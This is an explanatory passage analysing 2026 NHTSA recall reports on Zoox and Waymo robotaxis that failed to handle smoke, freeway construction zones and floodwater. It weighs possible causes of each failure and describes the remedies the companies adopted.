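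The smoke recall comes closest to a failure of detection. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers 105 Zoox robotaxis whose software may not detect and respond to heavy smoke. On June 20, an empty car entered a fire scene that was hidden by smoke and had no cones marking it. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and reversed under remote guidance. No one was hurt. A week before the recall, the top American car safety official had spoken of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency workers, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

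The event is consistent with a covariate shift, in which the smoke looked unlike anything in the training data. But Zoox said its update improved an existing ability to detect smoke, so smoke was not entirely new to the system. The sensors may also have been unable to penetrate the smoke, or a threshold may have been too high, and the report does not establish the cause.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 Waymo vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. In April, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo attributed the problem to the cars failing to recognise the construction zone "and/or" giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Unfamiliar images could explain only the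 first cause, because a car that recognises the cones and still drives between them has made the wrong choice among known hazards.

The remedy addresses both faults by improving recognition of construction zones, giving them higher priority, and slowing the car when it detects that it may be in one. Waymo also expanded remote assistance for cars that enter these zones.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit correctly detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it slowed down and drove on instead of stopping. The car was empty. WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026) reports that the floodwaters of Salado Creek in San Antonio swept it away and that crews recovered it four days later. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles because they may slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads.

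According to the report, the car detected the danger but responded too weakly, so this was not a failure to notice an unfamiliar situation. A policy trained on drivers who slow down for shallow puddles could learn to respond this way, but the report does not identify this as the cause.

On the day of the accident, Waymo's first remedy was to use weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This did not rely on the cars to detect the danger. Such limits work for hazards that can be predicted from forecasts and maps, but a fire can start on any street. Zoox also strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from fires, but it still had to improve how the cars detect smoke.
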